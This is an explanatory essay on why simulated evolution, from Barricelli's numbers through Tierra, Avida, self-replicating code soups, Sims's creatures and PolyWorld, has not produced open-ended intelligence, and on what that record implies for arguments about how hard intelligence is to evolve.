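# Why simulated evolution has not produced open-ended intelligence, and what that says about how hard intelligence was to evolve

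## What simulated evolution was expected to show

Simulated evolution runs Darwin's process, or a simplified form of it, on a computer. The things that evolve may be short programs, rows of numbers, virtual animals or artificial neural networks, which are made of simple connected units that loosely imitate nerve cells. Researchers have run such experiments since 1953, some to understand life and others to get useful designs that nobody would have thought of. Much of the work was also motivated by the larger hope that a computer running this process for long enough might produce intelligence, since natural selection had produced the human brain without a plan or any understanding.

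Simulated evolution has produced parasites, working robot controllers and many designs that surprised the people who ran the simulations. It has not produced general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve many different kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Perhaps intelligence was very unlikely to evolve, or perhaps the experiments were too small or left something out. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the experiments could reasonably have produced, which depends on how simulated evolution works.

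### Copying, variation and selection

Evolution needs things that copy themselves, with occasional inherited changes that affect how many copies they leave. Suppose a computer's memory has room for 1,000 programs, each of which only copies itself, one instruction per step. A program of 100 instructions takes 100 steps to copy itself. Copying occasionally goes wrong, and one error drops ten instructions the program doesn't need. The shortened program takes only 90 steps.

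In 900 steps the long form doubles nine times and the short form ten times, so the ratio of short to long doubles. When the memory is full, the computer deletes programs at random, which on average leaves that ratio unchanged. The short form starts as one program against 999, and it may be deleted before it multiplies. If it survives, the two forms are about even after ten such periods, since 2^10 is 1,024, and after twenty the short form leads by roughly a thousand to one. The next useful error then occurs in a short program, and its benefit adds to the earlier one.

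The short programs took over because they copied faster, although nobody wrote a rule favouring them and an experimenter might have hoped for complexity. Selection works this way in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes, here mainly evolution, by building them in computers. Its typical subject is the digital organism, a program that copies itself with errors and competes for memory or processor time. Evolutionary computation instead uses variation and selection to search for solutions to a problem someone has set. The experimenter writes a fitness function, a rule that scores the candidates and determines which reproduce. In the example above, the experimenter might give every program a sum to do, keep the 100 whose answers came closest, and make ten mutated copies of each. Length would then stop mattering unless the score counted it.

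Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, described one system without a score and one with. In Tierra, built by the ecologist Tom Ray, programs competed for the processor of a simulated computer. They shrank, and parasites appeared that relied on larger programs to copy them. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved crawling robots made of bars and joints by measuring how well each one moved and mutating the best. A score like theirs directs the search, but only as far as the experimenter thought to reward. Once every candidate gets the maximum score, selection can no longer distinguish between them. Competition for survival has no maximum score, because the competitors keep changing, but it doesn't particularly tend towards anything an engineer would want.

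### Endless novelty and general intelligence

Complaints about simulated evolution tend to conflate its failure to keep producing new things with its failure to produce a mind. Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms. Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* names Earth's biosphere as the only known case. Tierra and similar systems eventually reach a plateau, where they stop producing anything new of consequence, though researchers disagree about how to measure this. Stuart Kauffman, a biochemist and one of the founders of artificial life, now thinks the field cannot achieve open-ended evolution at all. Living things keep turning old parts to new uses, as when feathers that had kept animals warm were later used for flight, and Kauffman holds that nobody can predict such uses.

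A system could avoid the plateau and still never produce intelligence. Life on Earth kept evolving for some three billion years before the first nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, date to less than a billion years ago. They also explain why selection often doesn't favour intelligence even where it would be useful. Intelligence can use more energy and delay maturity, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from what they learn. Much selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the race between immune systems and parasites. A simulated world could likewise keep producing new parasites and new defences forever without any inhabitant learning anything.

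Simulated evolution could also produce intelligence without being open-ended. An engineer might use a well-chosen score to breed a general problem-solver, and the run might then stop. Failure to be open-ended is therefore different evidence from failure to produce intelligence. A run that stalls while it contains only simple copiers ends long before it could test how hard brains are to evolve.

### Barricelli's numbers

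Simulated evolution has stalled since the field began. According to Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli loaded random numbers into the five-kilobyte memory of the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on March 3, 1953. His first report, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, appeared in Italian in 1954 and in English only in 2026 (Taylor 2026, *Barricelli translation and commentary published with free access!*). Its translators, Taylor and Bianchi (2026), argue in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"* that the report is, to the best of their knowledge, the first publication on experiments in computational evolution and artificial life.

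Barricelli wanted to know whether copying, mutation and selection are enough to start a process like biological evolution. His later paper *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) begins with a world that has only these three. Numbers sit in the squares of a long row, and fixed rules produce the next row. A 3 stays where it is and puts a copy three squares to the right, while a −3 puts its copy three squares to the left. When two numbers land on the same square, a rule replaces them with a number that may differ from both, which serves as a mutation. The numbers best suited to these conditions crowd out the rest, but nothing further evolves, because a number can only turn into another number.

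Barricelli's extra principle was symbiosis, or cooperation between different copiers. He changed the rules so that no number could multiply alone. A 3 on square 10 now moves to square 13 in the next row. But if square 13 of the present row holds a different number, say a 1, a second 3 appears on square 11, one square to the right of the starting point. Numbers that can multiply only alongside different numbers soon form groups that reproduce as wholes. One such group (5, −3, 1, −3, a gap, −3, 1 and another gap) took shape within a few generations and filled the row. Groups can also vary far more than single numbers. If each of *n* members has only two possible states, the group has 2^*n* possible forms, so twenty members allow about a million.

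On the Princeton machine, in rows of 512 numbers run for more than 5,000 generations, such groups crossbred, repaired damage and suffered from parasites, which were groups that could reproduce only alongside a host. But within a few hundred generations a single primitive variety would fill the whole row, after which collisions produced no mutations and nothing changed again. Barricelli prevented this by applying different mutation rules in different stretches of the row and by exchanging segments between parallel runs every 200 or 500 generations. In competition tests on organisms from a 1956 run, a form from generation 5,000 wiped out one from generation 1,800 in fewer than 30 generations, so selection had continued to improve at least the ability to survive in that row of numbers. Yet evolution had slowed after generation 1,800. Barricelli admitted that he did not properly understand why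 his remedies worked, and later attempts with other combinations of rules mostly failed.

Later still, Barricelli had his organisms play a game called TacTix, as Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Two groups competing for the same place would play each other, using strategies encoded in their own numbers, and the winner would reproduce. Better strategies evolved. Ashford and colleagues think this was probably the first experiment in evolutionary computation.

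### From evolution to machine intelligence

Barricelli was studying the origin of life, but others drew a conclusion about machines. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, conceded that after thirty years of effort human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever. But he found encouragement in nature. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he also used evolution as a guide to method, recommending work on roving robots because nearly all the intelligent creatures in nature are large animals that move about.

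The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in two steps. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means; if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom saw that this leaves open how people would do it, and that the answer changes what the argument has to assume. Their argument from problem difficulty allows engineers any method they like:

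1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building its equivalent is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably finish it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

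Their argument from evolutionary algorithms has the engineers imitate nature. It keeps the first two premises and continues differently:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as went into the relevant parts of natural history.
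4. Therefore simulated evolution will before long match some of nature's results, human-level intelligence among them.

In Shulman and Bostrom's Non-hard Intelligence scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve them. In their Hard Intelligence scenario, there is no such path, workable designs are rare, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life evolves human-level brains.

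Evolution produced human intelligence, and no simulation could cast doubt on that. It is much less certain that intelligence was therefore not hard to evolve, because any beings who ask the question will find that it evolved on their planet, however lucky they were. Simulations can help here because they let researchers see the runs that fail as well, which Earth's history does not.

How strongly a failed simulation supports Hard Intelligence depends on how likely the simulation was to fail even if intelligence were not hard to evolve. Suppose someone initially considers Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally probable, and is sure that a given simulation would fail if intelligence were hard. If the simulation had a nine in ten chance of success under Non-hard Intelligence, its failure makes Hard Intelligence ten times as probable as the alternative. If it had only a one in a thousand chance,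 its failure barely moves the odds, from even to 1,000 to 999. A success would be much stronger evidence. If general intelligence evolved in even one modest run, and nobody had built the answer in beforehand, it would be very hard to keep believing that the odds of intelligence evolving were one in 10^1000.

Simulations mostly cannot test the step from what evolution did to what engineers can do. That step rests on optimism about human ingenuity, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that this optimism needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. If engineers built an intelligent machine by a method quite unlike evolution, the argument's conclusion would be true, but their success would show nothing about how easily intelligence evolves.

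The record bears more directly on the premise about computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward repeat of natural history was far out of reach, so the argument works only if simulated evolution can be vastly more efficient than natural evolution. They thought it might be, because an engineer can select for intelligence and little else, and can arrange a smooth series of harder and harder tests. Seventy years of experiments with scores, tests and artificial worlds give some idea of how much computing power such methods save in practice.

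### Three readings of the record

In 2001, after years of disappointing results, Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, asked why models of living systems never worked as well as the biology. He considered four explanations. First, researchers might have a few parameters wrong, such as using populations of a thousand when they needed a hundred thousand. Brooks doubted this, since somebody would surely have found the right values by chance. Second, the models might be too simple, below some threshold of complexity. Third, they might need more computing power, as chess programs had. The essential ideas behind Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, existed by 1965, but Deep Blue examined 200 million moves a second while its ancestor had managed a few thousand, and to Kasparov it seemed to play as though it had a plan. Fourth, the models might lack something fundamental that nobody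 had yet imagined. Brooks compared this to simulating elastic objects without knowing about mass, so that they fall correctly but collide incorrectly.

The same disagreement had come up over AI in general. An unsigned 1976 note, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, expressed doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

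There are three possible explanations for why simulated evolution has not produced open-ended intelligence. The hard-route reading is that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve. The scale reading is that simulations were far smaller and poorer than nature, with too few organisms, too little time and too little environment richness, which means the number of different problems, resources and interactions that a world offers its inhabitants. The missing-ingredient reading is that simulations lack some mechanism that more computation alone would not supply. Barricelli's view combined the last two. He thought mutation and selection were insufficient without symbiosis, but with symbiosis, a large enough world and enough time, he saw no reason in principle why his numbers should not become as complex as living things.

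Each reading implies a different result for further experiments. If the problem is scale, bigger and richer worlds should evolve for longer and get further before they stop. If a mechanism is missing, they should stop at about the same point however much computation they use, until somebody adds it. If the route to intelligence is hard, even a simulation that never ran out of novelty should almost never get there. More than one reading may be true, and it can be hard to tell which one a result supports. For example, when Barricelli applied different rules in different stretches of the row, the change could count equally as making his world richer or as adding a mechanism that the uniform world lacked. Researchers also cannot simply copy the list of necessary mechanisms from nature. As the philosopher Carol Cleland told Scientific American, studying the characteristics of known life does not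 guarantee that they are necessary.

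## Experiments with self-replicating programs

In Barricelli's experiments, the rules of the simulated world copied the numbers, so evolution could change which numbers filled a row but not how copying worked. In Tom Ray's Tierra, the programs copied themselves. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that a simulator that does the copying must also contain the rules for choosing what to copy, and that such a system can never be as creative as natural selection. Programs that copy themselves can evolve advantages that the experimenter never thought of. Ray hoped for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution in which many of the main groups of animals appeared.

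### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray designed a language in which changes are less likely to do so. It has only 32 instructions, and programs refer to places in memory by short patterns of 0s and 1s instead of by number. Each jump instruction comes with a pattern, and the program continues from the nearest place that holds the opposite pattern. For example, a jump with the pattern 0001 leads to the nearest 1110.

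A run starts with a single program of 80 instructions, which Ray wrote by hand. It copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, a loop that copies one instruction at a time into the new block.
4. It divides, which gives the copy a processor of its own. The parent then goes back to the second step and makes another copy.

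Tierra's operating system gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. Ray could make the slices equal, which favours short programs, or proportional to program length, which favours neither short nor long ones. When the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts killing the programs at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up when they make errors, so the reaper usually kills the oldest programs first but reaches faulty ones sooner. Random bit flips mutate the programs, at a rate of about one per 10,000 instructions executed and one per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

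A program can write only in its own block and in the one it has reserved for its offspring, but it can run code anywhere. This rule made parasites possible. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copy procedure and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. A single flipped bit can turn the first pattern into the second. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring has no copy procedure. When the offspring calls the missing procedure, the search for its pattern continues into neighbouring memory. If a complete program lies within a few hundred instructions, the offspring uses that program's copy procedure. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They did no direct harm to their hosts but competed with them for memory and processor time. When hosts became scarce, the parasites could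 not reproduce, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could exploit them. Ray also found 80-instruction programs that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copy procedure, they reset its processor so that it copied them from then on, and they drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were close relatives, and among them evolved 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters of 27 instructions invaded these groups by sitting between two neighbours and capturing the processor as it passed.

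Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the shortest program that could copy itself unaided had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Later retellings often confuse this program with the 45-instruction parasite. Other runs, which differed only in their random numbers, got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions however long they continued. They had reached local optima, designs that no small change improves although a better design exists.

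The cleverest program evolved in a run of fifteen billion instructions. The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start. A descendant of 36 instructions copied three instructions before each check, which reduced the processor steps per copied instruction from ten to six. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. Ray fairly described it as a case of evolution producing greater complexity, but the change only made copying more efficient.

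Ray also made long runs in which selection favoured neither short nor long programs. The common program lengths stayed in the eighties for up to 1.4 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions, and Ray never saw them move to a substantially different range after that. Two populations died out, probably because programs had grown so long that hardly any could copy themselves accurately.

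The plateaus were mostly due to Tierra's environment. Memory was the same everywhere, and the operating system allocated processor time almost uniformly. A program could do better only by using less processor time to copy itself, or by exploiting other programs and avoiding exploitation. Ray expected the second kind of adaptation to keep prompting more, because every new program changes the environment of the others. It did so for several rounds, but there are only so many ways to use another program's copy loop. The ability to add or remember would have given a program no advantage. Tierra is therefore weak evidence about whether brains are hard to evolve, since they would have had no use there.

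### Tierra on a network

Ray's proposed solution was a larger and more varied world. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he planned to link many computers and let digital organisms evolve freely among them, again aiming for a Cambrian explosion. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (1996), he hoped to get thousands of people to run the software so that programs could move from machine to machine.

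The plan was based on the idea that animals became complex because their cells became different and worked together. *Evolution of Complexity*, an account of the network project, presents this idea and links the richest evolution on Earth to the change from single-celled to many-celled life. In Tierra, the equivalent of a cell was a thread, one of several processors running the same program at once. In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, Thearling and Ray (1994) had already started with an ancestor that had two threads, each copying half of the program, and found that selection increased the number of threads up to the maximum the system allowed. But all these threads did the same job.

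Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, began their network experiment with a program that grew into ten cells, two for reproduction and eight for sensing. The sensing cells gathered data on network conditions, which a program could use to find processor time. The programs continued to evolve, but the digital Cambrian explosion never came. The organisms were more complex than the 80-instruction ancestor, but the experimenters had written the ten cells and two tissues into the first organism. Although the world was larger and its conditions varied, the only thing worth sensing was where to find more processor time.

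### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida, another system of self-replicating programs, rewards programs for tasks other than copying themselves. A program that reads in numbers and outputs the correct result of certain logic operations gets more processor time, so it reproduces faster. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution builds something that needs many parts.

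The numbers are strings of 32 bits, and an operation compares two strings position by position (NOT needs only one string). Avida's language has a single logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 where both strings have a 1, and gives 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build all other operations from it. The hardest is EQU, which gives 1 wherever the two strings agree. Take the short strings 1100 and 1010. NAND turns them into 0111. NAND of that result with the first string gives 1011, and with the second string 1101. NAND of these two gives 0110, which marks the places where the original strings differ, an operation known as XOR. NAND of 0110 with itself gives 1001, which is EQU. The reward doubles with each NAND step that an operation needs:

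| Fewest NAND steps | Operations | Factor by which processor time rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

The factors multiply, so a program that performs all nine operations gets 2^25, or about 34 million, times the basic rate. Performing the same operation twice does not raise the rate further.

Each population consisted of 3,600 programs on a grid, where each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing, leaving space for new functions to evolve. The ancestor could not perform any logic operation, and even the easiest required more than one mutation.

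Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations under these conditions, each for nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor. EQU evolved in 23 of them. In principle 16 mutations would have been enough, but the lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. The researchers traced every step in one population, where EQU appeared at step 111, through one mutation, in a program of 60 instructions. When they disabled the instructions one at a time, they found that 35 were necessary for EQU and that 22 of those also served simpler operations. The last mutation completed a mechanism whose parts had nearly all evolved earlier, many of them for other uses.

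The simpler operations were stepping stones, intermediate forms that small changes can turn into a more complex one. To test how much they mattered, Lenski and colleagues set up 36 environments that each left one or two of the simpler operations unrewarded, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when all the operations were rewarded, a difference that chance could explain. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular stepping stone was essential.

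The researchers then rewarded only EQU, and none of 50 populations evolved it. These populations tried more programs than those rewarded for every operation, an average of about 21 million different programs compared with 12 million, because their programs were smaller and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and selection did not favor programs that were closer to EQU but could not yet perform it.

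Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful. In the traced population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had this version of the program. The next mutation in one of their lineages produced EQU, and when Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared. Among the 23 successful populations, five had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation. A complex ability can therefore evolve through harmful mutations, provided that a beneficial one follows before the few lineages carrying them die out.

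An obvious objection, which critics of evolution also raised, is that the experimenters rigged the result by rewarding exactly the operations from which EQU can be built. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires this, because complex features evolve where simpler ones are useful too. That seems right as a defence of the theory, but it leaves open whether the route to intelligence had useful steps all the way along. Avida cannot settle that question, because people chose the steps. The experiment does show that a failure can be misleading. Anyone who had seen only the 50 populations that failed might have concluded that EQU was nearly impossible to evolve, when rewarding a few simpler operations was enough to make it common.

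Avida rewarded nine operations, and the traced lineage performed all of them by step 306. After that, a mutation could help only by making the program more efficient, however long the run lasted.

Other rewards could favour abilities closer to intelligence, such as memory, but they would set a limit in the same way. Suppose programs earned processor time by following a trail on which some cues meant "turn left" or "turn right" and another meant "repeat the last turn". A program that remembered its last turn would earn more than one that did not, so selection would favour memory if it arose. But remembering more than one turn would earn no extra time, so selection would not favour it.

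### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a working replicator that a person wrote. If self-replication very rarely arises by chance, they skip what may be the hardest part. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random code instead.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran their main experiments in a language with ten instructions, which they called BFF. Each run starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and splits it again. A program can overwrite any part of the joined string, so it may change itself or its partner. There is no fitness function and no built-in step that copies programs. To detect replicators, the researchers used a measure based on how well a standard compression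 program shrinks the soup. Random bytes hardly compress, but a soup full of copies compresses well.

In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 rounds. They took over about as often without random mutation. Within 128 rounds, they took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so few of the replicators could have been there from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

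Two years later, some of the same researchers qualified this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that recognised individual replicators in *BFF* before they spread. On average, the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn at random. But only a few of the 256 possible bytes are instructions in BFF, and when half of the randomly drawn bytes were instructions, the first replicator appeared after about 450,000 programs, far fewer than the soup needed. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far the soup could assemble code from pieces that programs had copied earlier. Replicators still arose but no longer took over. In this system, interaction is therefore necessary for replicators to spread but not for the first one to appear, which bears on Barricelli's belief that cooperation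 between copiers was the missing principle.

How easily replication arises depends heavily on the language. In a version of the programming language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise, even after billions of executions. A replicator they wrote by hand spread readily, but the shortest they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. There are about 10^60 different strings of 25 bytes. Many of them might be replicators, but a random search would be likely to find one only if there were a great many. The researchers think length is a critical factor, though probably not the only one.

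The start of evolution looks easy in some of these soups and very unlikely in others, and nobody knows which of them the early Earth resembled. Evolution continued after replicators took over. In a version using the instructions of the Z80, a 1970s processor, replicators that copied two bytes at a time gave way to others that copied a whole block with a single instruction. But programs competed only to be copied, as in Tierra, and each had only 16 bytes in the Z80 soup and 64 in BFF.

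### Replicators that also had to compute

In July 2026 Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues combined the random beginning with tasks like Avida's in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled a world with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes and divided it into 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial to compute, from simple ones such as 2*n* to cubics such as *n*^3 + *n*^2 + *n*. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplying, so programs needed loops of repeated addition. A program that gave correct answers for three random inputs had a 100 percent chance of interacting with a partner when its turn came, less a deduction for slowness. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance. Correct answers gave a program only the opportunity to reproduce, so a program that couldn't copy itself gained nothing from them.

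Replication and problem-solving both evolved from the random start, but replication at first interfered with problem-solving. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators built around the block-copy instruction needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic. They took over even without tasks, because mutations damaged them less often, but they took over sooner when there were tasks.

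The niches mattered more than population size. In the standard set-up, five percent of pairings were with a program from anywhere in the world, so a solution to one task could reach a niche with a harder one. Without this exchange, the programs solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. With far more of it, solutions to the harder tasks became rarer again. Cicala and colleagues also gave the whole world one task at a time, so 32 times as many programs worked on each polynomial. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the easiest, and partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

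This result helps test whether simulated evolution has been limited by scale, because it separates the number of programs from the number of problems, which usually grow together. With the same total computation, adding problems to one world helped, while adding programs that worked on a single problem did not help much. At least in this small case, evolution had lacked a rich environment and some movement between environments, and more programs alone could not make up for that.

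The order of the tasks mattered too. When the whole world moved through the tasks in an order that looked sensible, from *n* to *n*^2 to *n*^3 and on to longer cubics, programs did poorly on the harder ones. They did much better with an order that went from 2*n* through *n*^2 + *n* and 2*n*^2 + *n* to the cubics, which Cicala and colleagues had taken from the ancestry of successful programs in earlier runs. The researchers found this order only after successful programs had evolved, whereas Shulman and Bostrom had hoped that engineers could save computation by arranging a smooth series of increasingly hard tests.

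Programs were also less successful at solving problems when they had to evolve the means of copying. When the system automatically made perfect copies of programs, more than 96 percent of runs on average solved the quadratic tasks, compared with roughly 50 to 60 percent when programs had to copy themselves. For the cubic tasks, the figures were 21 to 31 percent and 4 to 7 percent. Self-copying programs reached their solutions by more varied routes. But self-replication was a hindrance, at least for solving a fixed list of problems, although Ray had argued that it was essential to creative evolution.

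Programs could evolve efficient solutions within the 32-byte limit. In a larger world with 64 niches, one program evolved that computed *n*^6 + *n*^2 + *n* by repeatedly multiplying a running total by *n*, which takes less work than computing each power separately. Cicala and colleagues nevertheless say the limit restricted how complex solutions could become, as did the lack of any way for programs to cooperate on a task. Each niche also kept the same polynomial as its task for the whole run, so a program that solved it quickly and copied itself reliably had nothing further to gain.

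## Simulated creatures with brains, and the effect of larger and richer worlds

Tierra's programs had no use for a brain, but animals have to find food and mates and escape attackers, and a better brain can help with all of this. In the 1990s researchers began to evolve virtual animals with senses, muscles and simple nervous systems. Others later tested the scale reading directly by varying the size and difficulty of these animals' worlds.

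### Evolved bodies and controllers

In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, evolved creatures made of rectangular blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world with gravity, friction and collisions. Their bodies and controllers developed from genetic instructions rather than from a design by Sims. The instructions took the form of a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them.

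Each node described a block's size, the kind of joint that attached it to the previous block, and how many times the instruction could repeat. Each arrow specified where and at what angle to attach the next block. A node with an arrow back to itself produced a chain of similar segments, like the body of a snake. Two arrows to the same node produced two matching legs, so one mutation could lengthen both.

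Every node also contained a smaller graph of neurons, and each copy of a leg had its own copy of the leg's controller. Sensors measured joint angles, contact with surfaces and the direction of a light. The neurons could add, multiply, compare, store a value or produce a regular wave, and their output moved the joints.

Sims wrote a fitness function for each behaviour, scoring swimmers and walkers on speed, jumpers on height, and followers on how fast they approached a light placed in several positions. A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring replaced the rest. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

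The swimmers evolved paddles, flippers and long bodies that wound through the water. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms and others hopped or rocked themselves forward. Creatures also evolved to exploit weaknesses in the test. A tall creature could score well for walking by falling over, so Sims let every creature collapse before timing began.

In a second set of experiments, two creatures competed for a cube placed between them. After eight seconds the program measured each creature's distance from the cube, *d*1 and *d*2, and gave the first creature a score of 1 + (*d*2 − *d*1)/(*d*1 + *d*2). If the first creature ended one metre away and its opponent three metres away, the first scored 1.5 and the opponent 0.5. A creature could raise its score by getting closer or by keeping its opponent away. Some pushed the opponent aside, some covered the cube with their bodies, and the overall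 winner knocked the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead changed many times as one species evolved a way to beat the other's strategy.

But most of the creatures did the same thing whatever their opponent did. Only a few used their light sensors to follow the cube when it moved. Sims suspected that it was easier for a species to adapt over generations than for evolution to produce adaptable individuals. With only one or two species in a run, a fixed routine could be enough to win. Sims thought competing against many different opponents might favour more flexible creatures, because no single routine would beat every opponent.

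These runs show that bodies and controllers can evolve together quickly when the task is simple. They are poor evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because they lasted at most about 100 generations and hardly any of the tests required a creature to deal with something new.

### PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, hoped that evolving nervous systems in a simulated ecology might lead towards artificial intelligence. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) described a flat world in which creatures looked for food, mated, and killed and ate each other. Their bodies were simple coloured shapes, and most of what evolved was in their brains.

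To let the creatures see, the computer drew the world from each one's position at every step and fed the pixel colours into its brain. Certain neurons triggered built-in actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing the field of view and changing the brightness of part of the body. Every action used energy, and so did neural activity. Creatures regained energy by eating the food that grew around them or the bodies of the dead. When two creatures overlapped and both tried to mate, they produced a child with a mixture of their genes.

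The genes specified how many groups of neurons the brain had, how many neurons each group contained, and how densely the groups were connected, rather than listing each connection. A small mutation could therefore change many connections at once. Other genes set how fast learning changed the connections during a creature's life. PolyWorld used Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together.

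Yaeger did not want a fitness function, but most starting populations would have died out without help. When numbers fell too low, the program bred replacements from the creatures that had done best at eating, mating, moving and staying alive. Once a population could keep up its numbers through its own births, only survival and reproduction counted. Some populations could do this from the start, and others never could. The larger runs had about 300 creatures with up to 200 neurons each, and 500 generations took about a week on a graphics workstation.

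The first successful species were not very clever. An account in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian art and technology festival, describes "frenetic joggers" that ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. According to Yaeger's page of *Polyworld Movies*, this worked because the world had no barriers, its edges wrapped around, and there was plenty of food and company. Another species, the "indolent cannibals", stayed close together and lived off each other. Later creatures changed their behaviour in response to what they saw, and one film shows a creature that ignores a peaceful neighbour but runs away from one that attacks.

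A creature needs a better brain to run only from attackers than to jog all the time, but in an easy world the joggers were under no pressure to evolve one. PolyWorld's creatures could see, learn and interact, so their brains might still have kept improving as they competed.

### Whether PolyWorld's brains kept becoming more complex

To find out, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, recorded the activity of every neuron in every creature and calculated how complex it was. Their measure is high when neurons influence each other without all doing the same thing. In its simplified form it is

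*C* = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*x*ᵢ | *X* − *x*ᵢ)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures how varied and unpredictable its activity is. Each term in the sum is the entropy that remains in one neuron's activity when the activity of all the others is known.

If four neurons are each on half the time and switch independently, the network has four bits of entropy. Each neuron has one bit that the others do not help to predict, so *C* is 4 − 4 = 0. If all four always switch together, the network has one bit of entropy and each neuron can be predicted from the others, so *C* is 1 − 0 = 1. If they form two independent pairs, and the neurons in each pair switch together, the network has two bits and each neuron can be predicted from its partner, so *C* is 2 − 0 = 2.

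Complexity can also rise by chance. The starting brains were nearly as simple as PolyWorld allowed, so random mutations could hardly make them simpler. Yaeger and colleagues therefore ran each simulation twice. The first run used natural selection. The second repeated its births and deaths at the same times, but the program chose at random which creatures reproduced and which died. This kept population size and the amount of reproduction the same, but good behaviour no longer made a creature more likely to leave offspring.

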